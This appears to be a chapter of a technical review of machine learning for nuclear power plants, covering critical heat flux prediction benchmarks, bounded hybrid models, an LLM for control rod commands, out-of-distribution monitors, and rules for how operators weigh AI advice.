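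### The Nuclear Energy Agency's benchmark

Many more groups took part in a benchmark set out in OECD NEA's *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (2024). Participants trained models on 24,579 public measurements of critical heat flux in uniformly heated tubes, the same data behind the 2006 lookup table. The organisers then tested the models on 560 further measurements whose answers they had withheld. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. Thirty were neural networks, 17 were built from decision trees, and one used another statistical method.

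Within the range of the training data, the best models had errors between a third and a half of the lookup table's. About 250 of the withheld measurements lay outside that range, and the models were markedly less accurate on them. For tubes wider than 16 millimetres, the best models still had half the table's error, but others did much worse. For flows above 8,000 kilograms per square metre per second, the organisers could not compare the models with the table.

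Tree-based models seemed to perform better outside the range of the training data. A typical tree gives one fixed value for each region of the input space, so its predictions level off beyond the data, whereas a neural network's may keep rising or falling. The tree's predictions therefore avoid extreme values, but they can still be wrong.

The organisers also varied one input at a time while holding the others constant. Most models showed no obvious overfitting (memorising the training examples instead of learning the pattern behind them). But their predictions differed widely where there were no measurements, even within the overall range of the data. A model's output can therefore be unreliable even when each input is within its usual range.

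Uniformly heated tubes represent a reactor poorly because the heat in a reactor varies along each fuel rod. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (Iskhakov, 2025) collects data on uneven heating for the benchmark's second phase, which will also cover more complex geometries.

### From tubes to fuel bundles

In a fuel assembly, coolant flows between parallel rods and mixes from one gap to the next, and the grids that hold the rods disturb the flow. Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, applied models trained only on tube data to eight tests of a 25-rod bundle. The mean error was 21.3 per cent for the lookup table, 14.8 per cent for the network and about 6.4 per cent for a hybrid based on the table. The paper's headline figure for the hybrid is 1.30 per cent, but this is an average in which overpredictions and underpredictions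 cancel.

The direction of the errors matters more for safety than their average size. The lookup table's predictions were too low in all eight tests, which happened to be the safe direction. The hybrid was more accurate, but its predictions were too high in six of the tests.

The 2026 assessment repeated the comparison on 4,863 bundle experiments, using two versions of each model. One version used only local conditions, and the other also used the heated length of the channel.

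| Model | Median error, tubes | Median error, bundles | Bundle predictions wrong by more than 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 46% |
| Bowring correlation | 32.5% | 36.9% | 65% |
| Network, local | 7.6% | 20.2% | 39% |
| Network, with length | 5.4% | 18.3% | 32% |
| Table hybrid, local | 6.9% | 15.5% | 29% |
| Table hybrid, with length | 5.1% | 21.8% | 43% |
| Bowring hybrid, local | 7.7% | 28.7% | 57% |
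| Bowring hybrid, with length | 5.5% | 20.6% | 41% |

The table hybrid with length had the lowest error on tubes but came fifth on bundles, so an owner who chose a model by its tube results would not have picked the best one for bundles. The local table hybrid had the lowest median error on bundles, although the network with length had a slightly lower mean error (21.8 against 22.6 per cent). The local Bowring hybrid improved on the Bowring correlation but was worse than the plain lookup table, so owners cannot rely on a correction to make up for a poor base model.

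The lookup table and its hybrids also look better on the tube data than they should, because the measurements held back to test them had already been used to build the table. For this reason, the dryout study did not use the table as a base model. The bundle experiments are separate from the tube data, so they give a fairer comparison.

Most of the bundle conditions lay outside the range of the tube data used to train the models. A third had a larger channel diameter than any tube in the training data. When all the local inputs are taken together, only 49 per cent of the conditions lay inside the region enclosed by the tube data, and this falls to 36 per cent when heated length is included. In addition, a tube's diameter is the width of the pipe, whereas a bundle's is calculated from the area of the gap and the heated surface around it. Most of the learned models still beat the conventional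 methods, but Furlong and colleagues do not report errors separately for conditions inside and outside the training range, so it is hard to tell how far beyond their training data the models can safely be used.

### Bounding the correction

Nothing in the hybrid formula limits the size of the correction. Engineers can add a limit B with the same kind of clip that guards a control output:

y = f_physics(x) + min(max(g_learned(x), −B), B)

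If the network's correction to the physics model is limited to at most B in either direction, the hybrid's prediction stays within B of the physics prediction. Its error can therefore exceed the physics model's error by at most B.

In the CTF tube tests, the Bowring correlation's worst error was 109 per cent, but its hybrid's worst was 607 per cent, which means the hybrid predicted about seven times the measured value. If B had been 20 per cent of the Bowring prediction, the hybrid's worst error could not have exceeded about 151 per cent.

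Bounding the learned correction does not protect against a physics model that is badly wrong. The Biasi correlation's worst error in the same tests was about 4,630 per cent, and the hybrid model built on it still had a worst error of 4,446 per cent. A tight bound would have left even less room to correct the error.

Engineers could let the correction lower the predicted critical heat flux by any amount but raise it only slightly, because a high prediction is more dangerous than a low one. In the eight bundle tests, a 20 per cent limit on increases would have put all eight hybrid predictions below the measured values. The mean error would have risen from 6.4 to about 9.1 per cent, still less than half of the lookup table's. The 20 per cent limit is an illustration, and eight tests of one bundle are too few to set a real one. An owner would need to choose the limit from separate data and then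 test it on new cases.

### Penalising violations of an equation

Physics can also enter through the training formula. Physics-informed training minimises

(1/N) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ × (1/M) × Σ rⱼ²

The first term is the usual average error on N measurements, where ŷᵢ is the prediction and yᵢ the measured value. The second term measures how badly the model violates an equation at M chosen points, where rⱼ is the size of the violation at point j. The number λ sets the weight of the equation relative to the data. The M points need no measurements, so engineers can place them where experiments are scarce.

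For a uniformly heated tube, the equation could be the heat balance

steam quality = 4qL / (GDh) − s/h

Here q is the heat flux, L the heated length, G the flow per square metre, D the diameter, h the heat needed to boil a kilogram of water, and s the heat needed to bring a kilogram of the incoming water to boiling point. In one example, the tube is 2 metres long and 8 millimetres wide, the flow is 2,000 kilograms per square metre per second, h = 1,000 kJ/kg and s = 300 kJ/kg. A heat flux of 1,000 kW/m² then gives a steam quality of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If a network predicted a heat flux of 1,100 kW/m² and a quality of 0.2, the balance would give a quality of 0.25 for that flux, and training would penalise the difference of 0.05.

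One benchmark entry, from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, used physics-informed networks to address a weakness in the data, which is that heated length correlates with critical heat flux in the tube experiments but does not directly cause it. Nearly all the other models used heated length as an input.

The penalty makes violations less likely but does not rule them out. An average squared violation of 0.0001 could mean a violation of 0.01 everywhere, or of 0.1 at one point in a hundred and none elsewhere. Training can also produce a larger violation if that improves the fit to the measurements enough. The penalty applies only during training, so the finished network can still violate the equation on a new input.

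The equation can also be wrong for the plant. The heat balance above assumes that all the heat stays in one channel. In a fuel bundle, coolant carries heat into neighbouring channels, so a network trained to satisfy that equation would learn the wrong physics.

Engineers can enforce some physical laws exactly by building them into the calculation. For example, if a pipe splits into two branches, a neural network can predict the flow in one, and a conventional program can subtract it from the total to get the other. The two flows then always add up to the total, though the split between them may still be wrong.

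### Training on a simulator: "Agentic Physical AI"

A simulator can generate examples that would be too dangerous or expensive to collect at a plant. It can also guide a model's training by scoring the model's answers, as in the reinforcement learning that Lim and colleagues used for their salt-cooled reactor. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) used the reactor simulator KOMODO to make the training examples and test the finished model, but not to score the model's answers during training.

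The researchers started with a small language model of 360 million weights and trained it to write control rod commands as strings of numbers. Each training example contained a starting power, a target power and six numbers for the positions, timing and speeds of two groups of rods, known as banks. The first stage of training used only the six rod numbers, to teach the model what a valid command looks like. The second taught it to match commands to changes in power. A model trained without the first stage succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of tests.

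Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 new commands from each version of the model through KOMODO and compared the final power with the target.

| Training examples | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

More examples clearly helped. For comparison, a simple rule that moved the rods in proportion to the requested change came within 5 per cent in 40.7 per cent of tests, and a version with six different settings did so in 75.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues point out that neither represents the best conventional control, and they plan a comparison with stronger methods.

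Some results were worse than the average. The largest model met the 5 per cent test for every power change of 10 per cent or more, but for only 86 per cent of smaller changes. When it moved both banks together, it succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts. The paper also gives the worst error as under 2 per cent, which cannot be right, because 2.6 per cent of the runs missed the target by more than 5 per cent.

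Lee and colleagues argue that the model learned a reliable strategy on its own, because it moved only the second bank in 76 per cent of runs, while only 30 per cent of the training examples did so. But the version trained on 1,000 examples already moved only the second bank in 78 per cent of runs, even though most of its commands failed. The pattern may be due more to the starting positions, which were the same in every test and left the second bank partly inserted.

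The tests were also much simpler than running a reactor. The model issued one command and could not adjust it as the power changed. Only the final power was scored, so a command that briefly overshot a limit could still pass. KOMODO supplied both the training examples and the test, the same weakness as in the tests by Lim and colleagues. Lee and colleagues also obtained a success rate above 94 per cent with a second, simpler simulator after training the model for it. This tests whether the method can be reused, but doesn't test whether either simulator matches a plant.

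The paper states that it does not cover abnormal operation, faulty sensors or the model's uncertainty. It presents the model as one possible component within defence-in-depth, not as a safety system in itself. Training on simulated examples does not replace a trial run of each command before use.

### Why built-in physics is not an independent check

A hybrid's physics prediction is not an independent check on its output. If an engineer compares the table hybrid's output with the lookup table, the table's error is in both and cancels, so the difference is only the correction.

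If the true critical heat flux is 1,000 kW/m² but the table gives 1,200 and the network adds a correction of 20, the hybrid predicts 1,220. The table and the hybrid differ by less than 2 per cent, but both are at least 20 per cent too high. Comparing them is a useful test of the network because it can reveal an unusually large correction, but it cannot reveal an error in the table.

Replacing the hybrid with a network without a physics term would not fully solve the problem, because the lookup table and the networks in these studies are based on the same tube measurements. A fault in those data could cause errors in both.

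Different models can also depend on the same calculation for their inputs. The 2026 assessment used the same coolant conditions from CTF for every model, which made the comparison fair. But those conditions depend on an uncertain figure for how strongly coolant mixes between channels. In one example bundle, changing that figure alone altered the margin ratio by more than 45 per cent. If the figure were wrong, the correlations, networks and hybrids could all produce misleading predictions, so agreement among them would not show that they were right.

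An independent check therefore needs different measurements and a separate flow calculation as well as a different formula. One option is to use a correlation fitted to tests of the plant's own fuel design and take the coolant conditions from another program.

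## Detecting conditions the AI was not trained on

Most of the fuel bundle tests fell outside the range of the tube data used to train the critical heat flux models. Researchers can determine this after a study, but at a plant, someone has to detect that an input is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data) before anyone acts on the output.

### Where the training data run out

Plant sensors produce data constantly, but nearly all of it comes from normal running. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish regulator, notes that equipment failures are infrequent and safety-related events very rare. Developers therefore use simulators. Among 76 references that stated their data source, 67 per cent of the applications used simulated data. A simulator can produce any number of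 accidents, but only of the types that people have thought to simulate.

Developers train models to minimise average error, so rare events have little influence on the result. If one example in 1,000 shows a leaking valve, a model that classifies every valve as healthy is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Developers can correct for this by giving rare events a larger share of the training data, as Adelard suggests for different types of leak when training a leak monitor. This helps only with the types of leak that developers have foreseen.

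A model's own confidence value may give no warning. Suppose a network sorts pump vibrations into three classes: healthy, worn bearing and bent shaft. It computes a score s for each class and converts the scores into shares of 100 per cent:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

If a network with three classes gives them scores of 8, 2 and 1, the softmax function converts these to percentages, with 99.7 per cent for the first class. The percentages always add up to 100, and there is no class for "none of these". If the pump develops a cracked impeller, which was not in the training data, the network still has to choose one of its three classes. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) warns that a model may label a new fault as healthy, which could be worse than naming the wrong fault.

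### Environment monitors and health monitors

Adelard distinguishes two kinds of monitor that could reveal conditions the AI was not trained on. An environment monitor checks that the operating conditions and the AI's inputs stay within a range known to be safe. A health monitor checks the model's internal state for signs of uncertainty. Both differ from behaviour monitors, which check outputs against rules.

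| Method | What it computes | Usual threshold | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Whether each input lies between two limits | The lowest and highest values in the training data | Inputs can be judged one at a time |
| Distance | How far an input lies from the training data | A high percentile of the distances for familiar data | Inputs that are close together lead to similar behaviour |
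| Reconstruction error | The difference between an input and a network's copy of it | A high percentile of the errors on familiar data | The network copies only familiar inputs well |
| Ensemble disagreement | The spread of several networks' answers | A high percentile of the spread on familiar data | The networks diverge where they lack data |
| Conformal prediction | A threshold for another method's score, or an interval around a prediction | Set by the false alarm rate the designers accept | New cases come from the same source as the calibration cases |

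The first three methods need only the inputs, so they can work as environment monitors. Ensemble disagreement is a form of health monitoring. Designers can also look for unfamiliar patterns in a network's hidden layers, which are the calculations between its input and output. *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026) does this for metal welding.

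### Two normal readings, one abnormal combination

In this invented example, a model's training data contain reactor power and feedwater flow, each between 50 and 100 per cent of its full value. Both have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 12. Their correlation is 0.95, because a reactor needs more feedwater at higher power. The model receives a power of 90 and a flow of 63. Both values are in range, so they pass a range check. But the steam generators are losing water faster than the pumps replace it, and the training data contain nothing similar.

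The Mahalanobis distance catches this because it takes account of how variables move together. For two variables, it is

D = √[(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the two readings differ from their means, and ρ is the correlation.

| Power | Flow | z₁ | z₂ | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 63 | 1.25 | −1 | 7.1 |

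If the training data follow a normal distribution, 99 per cent of familiar pairs have a distance below about 3. A threshold of 3 would accept the first pair and reject the second.

The formula treats the training data as one cluster around a mean. If a plant's data came only from shutdown and full power, the mean would lie between the two, and the formula could give a half-power reading a small distance even though the training data contained no such readings. Measuring the distance to the nearest few training examples avoids this problem, but it requires enough examples in every familiar condition.

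*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) uses a Mahalanobis distance to decide when to trust a fast network that imitates MAAP, a simulator of severe accidents. The data came from 11,000 simulations of one type of accident, in which the OPR1000, a South Korean pressurised water reactor, loses the water that cools its pumps and other components. The network forecasts ten quantities over 72 hours in five-minute steps. Each forecast becomes an input to the next, so errors can build up.

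In tests on 1,100 held-back scenarios, 3.8 per cent of the forecasts failed, meaning they were less accurate than a flat line at the average value. The researchers then computed distances from the network's own forecasts, without running MAAP, and set a strict threshold at the 40th percentile of a calibration set. Of 550 other scenarios, the screen accepted 36.8 per cent, none of which failed, and sent the rest to MAAP.

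The screen removed much of the benefit of the network's speed. If 3.8 per cent of the 550 forecasts failed, it rejected about 16 forecasts that had not failed for each one that had. The definition of failure was also lenient, so an accepted forecast could still be poor. Every scenario involved the same type of accident. MAAP's records also gave the network the times at which equipment started and stopped, which nobody would know in advance during a real accident.

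### Reconstruction and forecast errors

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its inputs into fewer numbers and is trained to rebuild the inputs from them. In the feedwater example, a very simple one could keep only the average of power and flow, since the two normally rise and fall together. It would rebuild 90 and 87 as 88.5 each, an error of 1.5, and 90 and 63 as 76.5 each, an error of 13.5.

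This autoencoder would also perfectly rebuild an input with power and flow both at 120 per cent, although no training example exceeded 100 per cent. A range check would catch that input, so the two methods work better together. More complex autoencoders can have similar blind spots, which are harder to find.

A large difference between a forecast and the later reading can also suggest unfamiliar conditions. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) trained a network on normal data from PUR-1, Purdue University's teaching reactor, to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead from eight signals. The detector raised an alarm if the average error exceeded 0.07 over five seconds or 0.04 over a minute, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the training data.

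The researchers tested the detector on normal running, fast power changes, reactor trips and three sets of data with falsified readings.

| Test data | False alarms, share of seconds | Falsified seconds detected |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.8% | – |
| Fast power changes | 0.1% | – |
| Reactor trips | 0.8% | – |
| Falsified readings, three sets | None | 80–81% |

The paper reports 93 per cent accuracy on the falsified data. Judging by its figures, only about a third of the seconds in that data were falsified, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 66 per cent of the time. The paper's detector did eventually catch every falsified episode, and most of the seconds it missed came at the start of an episode.

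Averaging clearly improved accuracy. When Dahm and colleagues judged each second separately, accuracy on the falsified data was only 66 to 77 per cent, depending on the threshold. But longer averages delay the alarm, so the detector also uses a short one. The results come from real reactor signals, but PUR-1 has a thermal output of only 10 kilowatts, and falsified readings are just one kind of unfamiliar input.

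### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights, and sometimes on different parts of the data. For M networks, the disagreement on input x is the standard deviation of their answers:

s(x) = √[(1/(M − 1)) × Σ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²]

Here fₘ(x) is the answer from network m and f̄(x) is the average answer. If five networks predict fuel temperatures of 608, 610, 611, 609 and 612 °C, s is about 1.6 °C. If they predict 560, 640, 600, 690 and 610 °C, s is about 48 °C, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

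Dropout, a method that takes less computation, runs one network many times with different parts randomly switched off. Bayesian neural networks instead assign each weight a range of likely values.

All these methods can understate the uncertainty. The networks in an ensemble learn from similar data, so they can all give the same wrong answer. If every training example of a falling steam generator level came from a pump failure, all five networks might diagnose a pump failure when the real cause was a broken pipe.

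Adelard applies this caution to all confidence values, including those a model learns to produce alongside its answers and those based on how much an answer changes when the input changes slightly. It regards them as approximations at best and advises against treating them as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations. A stated confidence of 99 per cent does not mean that the model is wrong once in 100 cases.

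### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked threshold with one tied to a chosen false alarm rate, α. Designers compute a score, such as a distance or reconstruction error, for n calibration cases that they kept out of training. They rank the scores from smallest to largest and set the threshold at rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) applies this rule to reconstruction errors from a space launcher. With 99 cases and an α of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. With 50 cases and an α of 1 per cent, the formula gives rank 51, which does not exist, so the designers need more cases or have to accept more false alarms.

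The rule can also put an interval around a prediction. If the score is the size of the prediction error and the threshold is 6 °C, a forecast of 310 °C becomes an interval from 304 to 316 °C. A later reading outside the interval triggers an alarm. In this basic form, the interval has the same width for every input, so it gives no warning of an unfamiliar input until the reading arrives.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as if they had all been drawn at random from the same source. Successive readings from one accident do not meet this condition because each depends on the ones before it.

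*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by treating each complete accident run as one case. Its system, SCOPE, groups similar accidents and scores each stretch of a run by its distance from the nearest training examples. SCOPE then uses the highest score in the run to determine whether to reject the run as unknown.

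The tests used a public set of simulated nuclear accidents, with whole accident families withheld from training. The article reports that false alarms stayed within the chosen limits and that SCOPE rejected unseen kinds of accident in good time.

SCOPE's guarantee limits how often the system raises a false alarm by rejecting a known accident, but not how often it accepts an unknown one. A detector that never rejected anything would also meet this limit. The guarantee may not hold at a real plant, because the calibration runs come from simulations, not real accidents.

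### Why Adelard advises against heavy reliance

Adelard expects every AI system to have a way to check that its inputs stay within the intended conditions, but concludes that owners should not currently rely heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution errors. Its main reason is that such a monitor learns what counts as familiar from the training data, so it shares many of the AI's weaknesses. For example, if a faulty thermometer distorted the training data, both the AI and the monitor would treat the distorted readings as normal. Another problem with health monitors is that they are usually part of the AI or depend on its outputs.

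Some detection methods also require changes to the AI itself, which can make its answers less accurate. Adelard would rather developers made the AI more robust to unfamiliar inputs and used the hazard analysis to examine what happens if one goes undetected. In practice, they would assume that the monitor has missed a new kind of accident and check that the other layers can still protect the plant.

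Detection is easier if the operational envelope has simple boundaries. An owner might allow the AI to act only with all the coolant pumps running and power above 80 per cent, conditions that conventional logic can check. The strictest rule would let the AI act only on inputs that someone has already tested, but this would remove much of the reason for using a model that can generalise. Changes to the plant can also help. If a camera system was trained in bright light, the owner can install more lamps and monitor the light level instead of using a complicated test of image quality.

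Even a perfect detector would withdraw the AI during an unfamiliar accident, just when the operators might most want help, so they need to be able to manage such an accident without it.

### Slow drift

Conditions can also move away from the training data gradually, which engineers call data drift. Suppose a pressure sensor's readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, and ageing has added a constant error of 0.3 per cent. A single reading would look normal, but the average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.05 per cent, so engineers could detect the error by comparing that average with a reliable reference.

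A short forecast is a poor way to detect slow sensor drift. A sensor that drifts by 1 per cent a month changes by only about two millionths of a per cent in five seconds, and the recent readings used to make the forecast contain almost the same error. Dahm and colleagues leave sensor drift for future work.

As a pressurised water reactor uses up its fuel, operators gradually dilute the boron in the coolant to keep the reactor at power. With less boron, a change in coolant temperature has a stronger effect on the chain reaction. A model trained only on the first months after refuelling may therefore misjudge how the reactor will respond near the end of the cycle, even if the sensor readings are accurate.

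A distance or reconstruction error may show that something has changed, but engineers still have to find out whether it was the reactor or a sensor, because the remedies differ. They can retrain the model on new data if the reactor is behaving differently late in the fuel cycle. If a sensor has aged, retraining on its data would make the model treat false readings as normal, so technicians should recalibrate or replace the sensor first.

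Developers can prepare for drift by training the model on a wider range of conditions. Adelard notes that this may reduce its accuracy in the conditions it first operates in. However, a model trained on a narrower range may lose accuracy sooner as the plant changes.

### What retraining does to earlier tests

Retraining can correct for drift, but it produces a different model. In conventional software, engineers can usually trace which functions a change affects and repeat only the relevant tests, but retraining can change a network's output for any input, even one unrelated to the new data. According to Adelard, even a change in the order of the training examples can significantly affect the model, so any change to the data, algorithm or training process is likely to require complete revalidation.

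A new model can have different weaknesses from the old one even if their overall scores are similar. If each version passes 990 of 1,000 tests, the ten tests that the new version fails could be different from the ten that the old one failed. An operator who had learned when to distrust the old version would not know where the new one goes wrong. The owner would need to compare the results case by case and repeat the hazard analysis if new kinds of error appeared.

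Monitors also need updating when the model is retrained. If a health monitor measures distances inside the network, retraining changes the values it measures, and the old threshold no longer applies. An environment monitor that still used the old training data would reject the conditions the new model had learned.

Even if the model is unchanged, a replacement pump or a new type of sensor may change its inputs enough that earlier test data no longer represent the plant. Adelard advises owners to consider the work of keeping the safety case up to date while they are developing the system, because it may be feasible only where they expect very few changes. It would limit models that keep learning in service to uses where the plant can tolerate any behaviour they might develop.

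## AI as a secondary analysis, and the operator who weighs it

Monitors can miss an unfamiliar input, so an owner may prefer a decision that does not depend on the AI. In one option from the RegLab exercise, plant staff continue the conventional analysis, base the decision on it, and use the AI result only as a supplement. If the AI fails or the owner switches it off, staff can still base the decision on the conventional analysis.

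The owner still has to decide what staff may do when the secondary AI analysis disagrees with the conventional one. The owner could let staff use the AI analysis only to prompt further investigation, only to make the decision more cautious, or also to support relaxing a limit.

### One alert under three rules

In this invented example, operators at a plant must reduce the load on a feedwater pump if its bearing reaches 90 °C. The thermometer reads 84 °C, but an AI system trained on the pump's normal behaviour raises an alert because it predicts 78 °C at the current flow.

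If the AI may only prompt investigation, an engineer checks the bearing with a portable thermometer and takes an oil sample. The operators leave the pump alone unless these checks find a fault or the reading reaches 90 °C. If the AI may only add caution, the operators can reduce the load straight away, at 84 °C, but they must still reduce it at 90 °C whatever the AI reports.

Suppose the reading then climbs to 92 °C, and the AI attributes the rise to a drifting thermometer and estimates the real temperature at 86 °C. If operators are allowed to relax a limit on the AI's advice, they could keep the pump at full load. This avoids an unnecessary power reduction if the AI is right, but if it is wrong, a failing bearing keeps running above the limit meant to protect it.

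The rules lead to very different error rates. Suppose the conventional check misses 5 per cent of failing bearings and falsely alarms on 2 per cent of healthy ones, while the AI misses 20 per cent and falsely alarms on 5 per cent. For the table, also suppose that their errors are independent and that staff use the AI result whenever the rule allows.

| Rule | Failing bearings missed | Needless load reductions |
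|---|---|---|
| Conventional check alone | 5% | 2% |
| AI may only prompt investigation | 1% at best | 2% at best |
| AI may only add caution | 1% | 6.9% |
| AI may add caution or relax the limit | 20% | 5% |

Under the caution rule, the plant misses a failing bearing only if both checks miss it, which happens in 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 per cent of cases. This rule also produces more false alarms, because either check can cause one. Investigation avoids these extra false alarms if the engineer always reaches the right answer. In the last row, the AI can overrule the conventional check in both directions, so the conventional check, though still formally in place, no longer affects the outcome, and the plant has the AI's error rates.

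An owner can avoid this by requiring other evidence before anyone relaxes a limit. If a second, reliable thermometer reads 86 °C, that reading may be enough to justify keeping the pump at full load. Staff have then used the AI's estimate only to decide where to look, which the investigation rule already allows.

The cautious action is not always obvious, so the caution rule also needs care. For example, taking an emergency feedwater pump out of service for inspection may look prudent, but it leaves the plant with one fewer pump until the work is finished. The owner has to decide in advance which actions count as cautious and in which plant conditions.

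### When a clean result removes a check

Using AI can relax a safeguard without changing any numerical limit. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the British regulator's summary of a trial with industry, describes a proposal to use AI to inspect radiographs of welds. One component would sort the images into "cleared" and "with defects", and another would classify the defects as acceptable or needing action. A qualified radiographer would review every image with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared ones.

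The target, which ONR gives as the current industry standard, is to detect 90 per cent of actionable defects with 95 per cent confidence. If 100 welds had such defects and the AI detected exactly 90 per cent, it would miss ten. A radiographer who reviewed a random 5 per cent of the cleared images would have a 1 in 20 chance of seeing any particular one of those ten. The AI might still do as well as the radiographer it replaces, but it would not be a second opinion, because nobody else would look at most of the cleared images.

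The trial concerned welds and nuclear waste rather than a running reactor, but the same change could occur in operation if engineers stopped reviewing pump data whenever the AI raised no alert. An owner who wants a secondary analysis therefore needs a rule for what engineers do when the AI raises no alert, as well as when it raises one.

### How maintenance advice reaches the protection system

An AI tool's advice can affect safety even when it concerns equipment with no safety function. In the turbine example from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, following an AI tool's recommendation to drop maintenance tasks could cause more reactor trips and so place more demands on the protection system.

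To illustrate with invented figures, suppose turbine faults used to trip the reactor once every two years, and the reduced maintenance raises this to once a year. If the protection system fails on 4 in a million demands, the expected frequency of a failed trip after a turbine fault doubles from 2 to 4 in a million per year, even though the protection system is as reliable as before. The plant also needs its systems for removing decay heat after each trip.

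The owner would struggle to notice the change from the trip record alone. The plant would average two such trips in two years at the new rate, but two or more would occur by chance in about 26 per cent of two-year periods even at the old rate. Engineers would learn more from the condition of the turbine parts and the causes of each trip than from counting trips.

The tool's permitted use depends on which of the three rules applies. If its output may only prompt investigation, engineers review each maintenance task it proposes to drop and estimate the effect on reactor trips. If it may only add caution, it can bring a task forward but not remove one. Dropping a task is a relaxation, so an owner who buys the tool to reduce maintenance needs either the most permissive rule or a conventional analysis to justify each reduction.

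### When staff neglect the conventional analysis

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and to search less carefully for evidence against it. It can lead someone to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a fault because the system raised no alert.

In the pump example, the caution rule reduced missed failures from 5 to 1 per cent because staff did the conventional check as carefully as before. If they come to see the check as a formality and its miss rate rises to 25 per cent, the combined miss rate will be 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 per cent, the same as before the plant had the AI. If the check gets any worse, the plant will miss more failures than it did without the AI, even if the AI performs as its supplier promised.

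Adelard gives several causes of overreliance. Users may assume that the AI has considered everything they know, or that it works equally well on all inputs. They may doubt their own ability to do a complex task. They may base their trust on easy cases, or on how the system performed before the plant changed.

Nuclear operators have good reason to trust their instruments. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their control panels and compare one instrument channel with another. Operators usually cannot trace how a learned model reached its output. If an AI estimate appears beside ordinary readings in the same format, they may trust it equally without having as good a reason to. Adelard therefore wants the display to show clearly which information is less trustworthy, although this is difficult when the AI is meant to make information easier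 to read.

Too little trust is also a problem. Suppose one pump in 1,000 has a fault, and an AI detects 90 per cent of faults but gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of healthy pumps. Among 1,000 pumps, it would raise an average of about 0.9 true alerts and 20 false ones. About 4 per cent of its alerts would be true, and staff could easily learn to dismiss them all.

Staff skills can also fade over the years. ONR and its industry partners concluded that a safety case must consider how reliance on AI affects staff skills, awareness and safety culture, especially where people keep responsibility for the final decision. CNSC, ONR and the US NRC suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists. An owner could have staff complete some analyses without the AI and track their accuracy over time, to reveal any decline before the AI fails.

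### In command, in the loop or on the loop

Adelard distinguishes three levels of human oversight. The table applies each to the feedwater pump.

| Level | What it means | At the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-command | The AI acts only on request and only on specified tasks | An engineer asks the AI to assess the bearing |
| Human-in-the-loop | A person mediates all or key decisions | The AI proposes a lower load and an operator accepts or rejects it |
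| Human-on-the-loop | A person supervises and intervenes when necessary | The AI lowers the load and an operator can stop it |

AI is a secondary analysis only at the first two levels, because an AI that changes the load itself is making the decision. Human-in-command gives staff the most control, but an AI that waits for a request cannot warn them about a fault that nobody suspects. An owner who wants early warnings has to let the AI run continuously and limit what happens after an alert. Adelard cautions that human-in-the-loop oversight may not suit systems designed for rapid decisions or very large volumes of data.

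Terms such as "in the loop" describe who has authority, but not whether that person can recognise a mistake. An operator who must approve 200 recommendations in a shift is in the loop for all of them but may examine very few.

### What it takes to catch a mistake

Operators need enough time to check an output before they have to act. In the pump example, suppose they need 2 minutes to read the alert, 15 to have a colleague measure the bearing and 5 to reduce the load, or 22 minutes in all. The reading is 6 °C below its limit. If it rises by 0.2 °C a minute, they have 30 minutes, which is enough. If it rises by 0.5 °C a minute, they have only 12 and cannot finish the check before the reading reaches the limit. Under a caution rule, they could reduce the load at once and investigate afterwards.

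Operators also need information that comes from neither the AI nor its inputs. The thermometer in the control room can reveal that the AI has misread a trend, but if the thermometer is wrong, both it and the AI will mislead the operator. The portable thermometer can expose either error. Adelard notes that some wrong outputs have no visible symptoms because they are highly plausible, so operators cannot depend on noticing them. Physics-based diagnosis such as PRO-AID's could provide another comparison if it used different sensors from the AI.

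Adelard separates an operator's first suspicion of a mistake from confirming the error, finding its cause, preventing harm and correcting the system. The operator may have to report the problem to someone else who can act. To support this work, the system should keep logs, let users trace the data behind a result, and let them return to an earlier trusted state.

A competent operator understands the plant as well as the AI. Adelard argues that operators must in some sense be able to do the AI's task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. This may conflict with the reason for buying the system, since Adelard also recognises that an owner may want to employ less skilled and cheaper operators. An owner who does so removes part of the safeguard that the safety case relies on.

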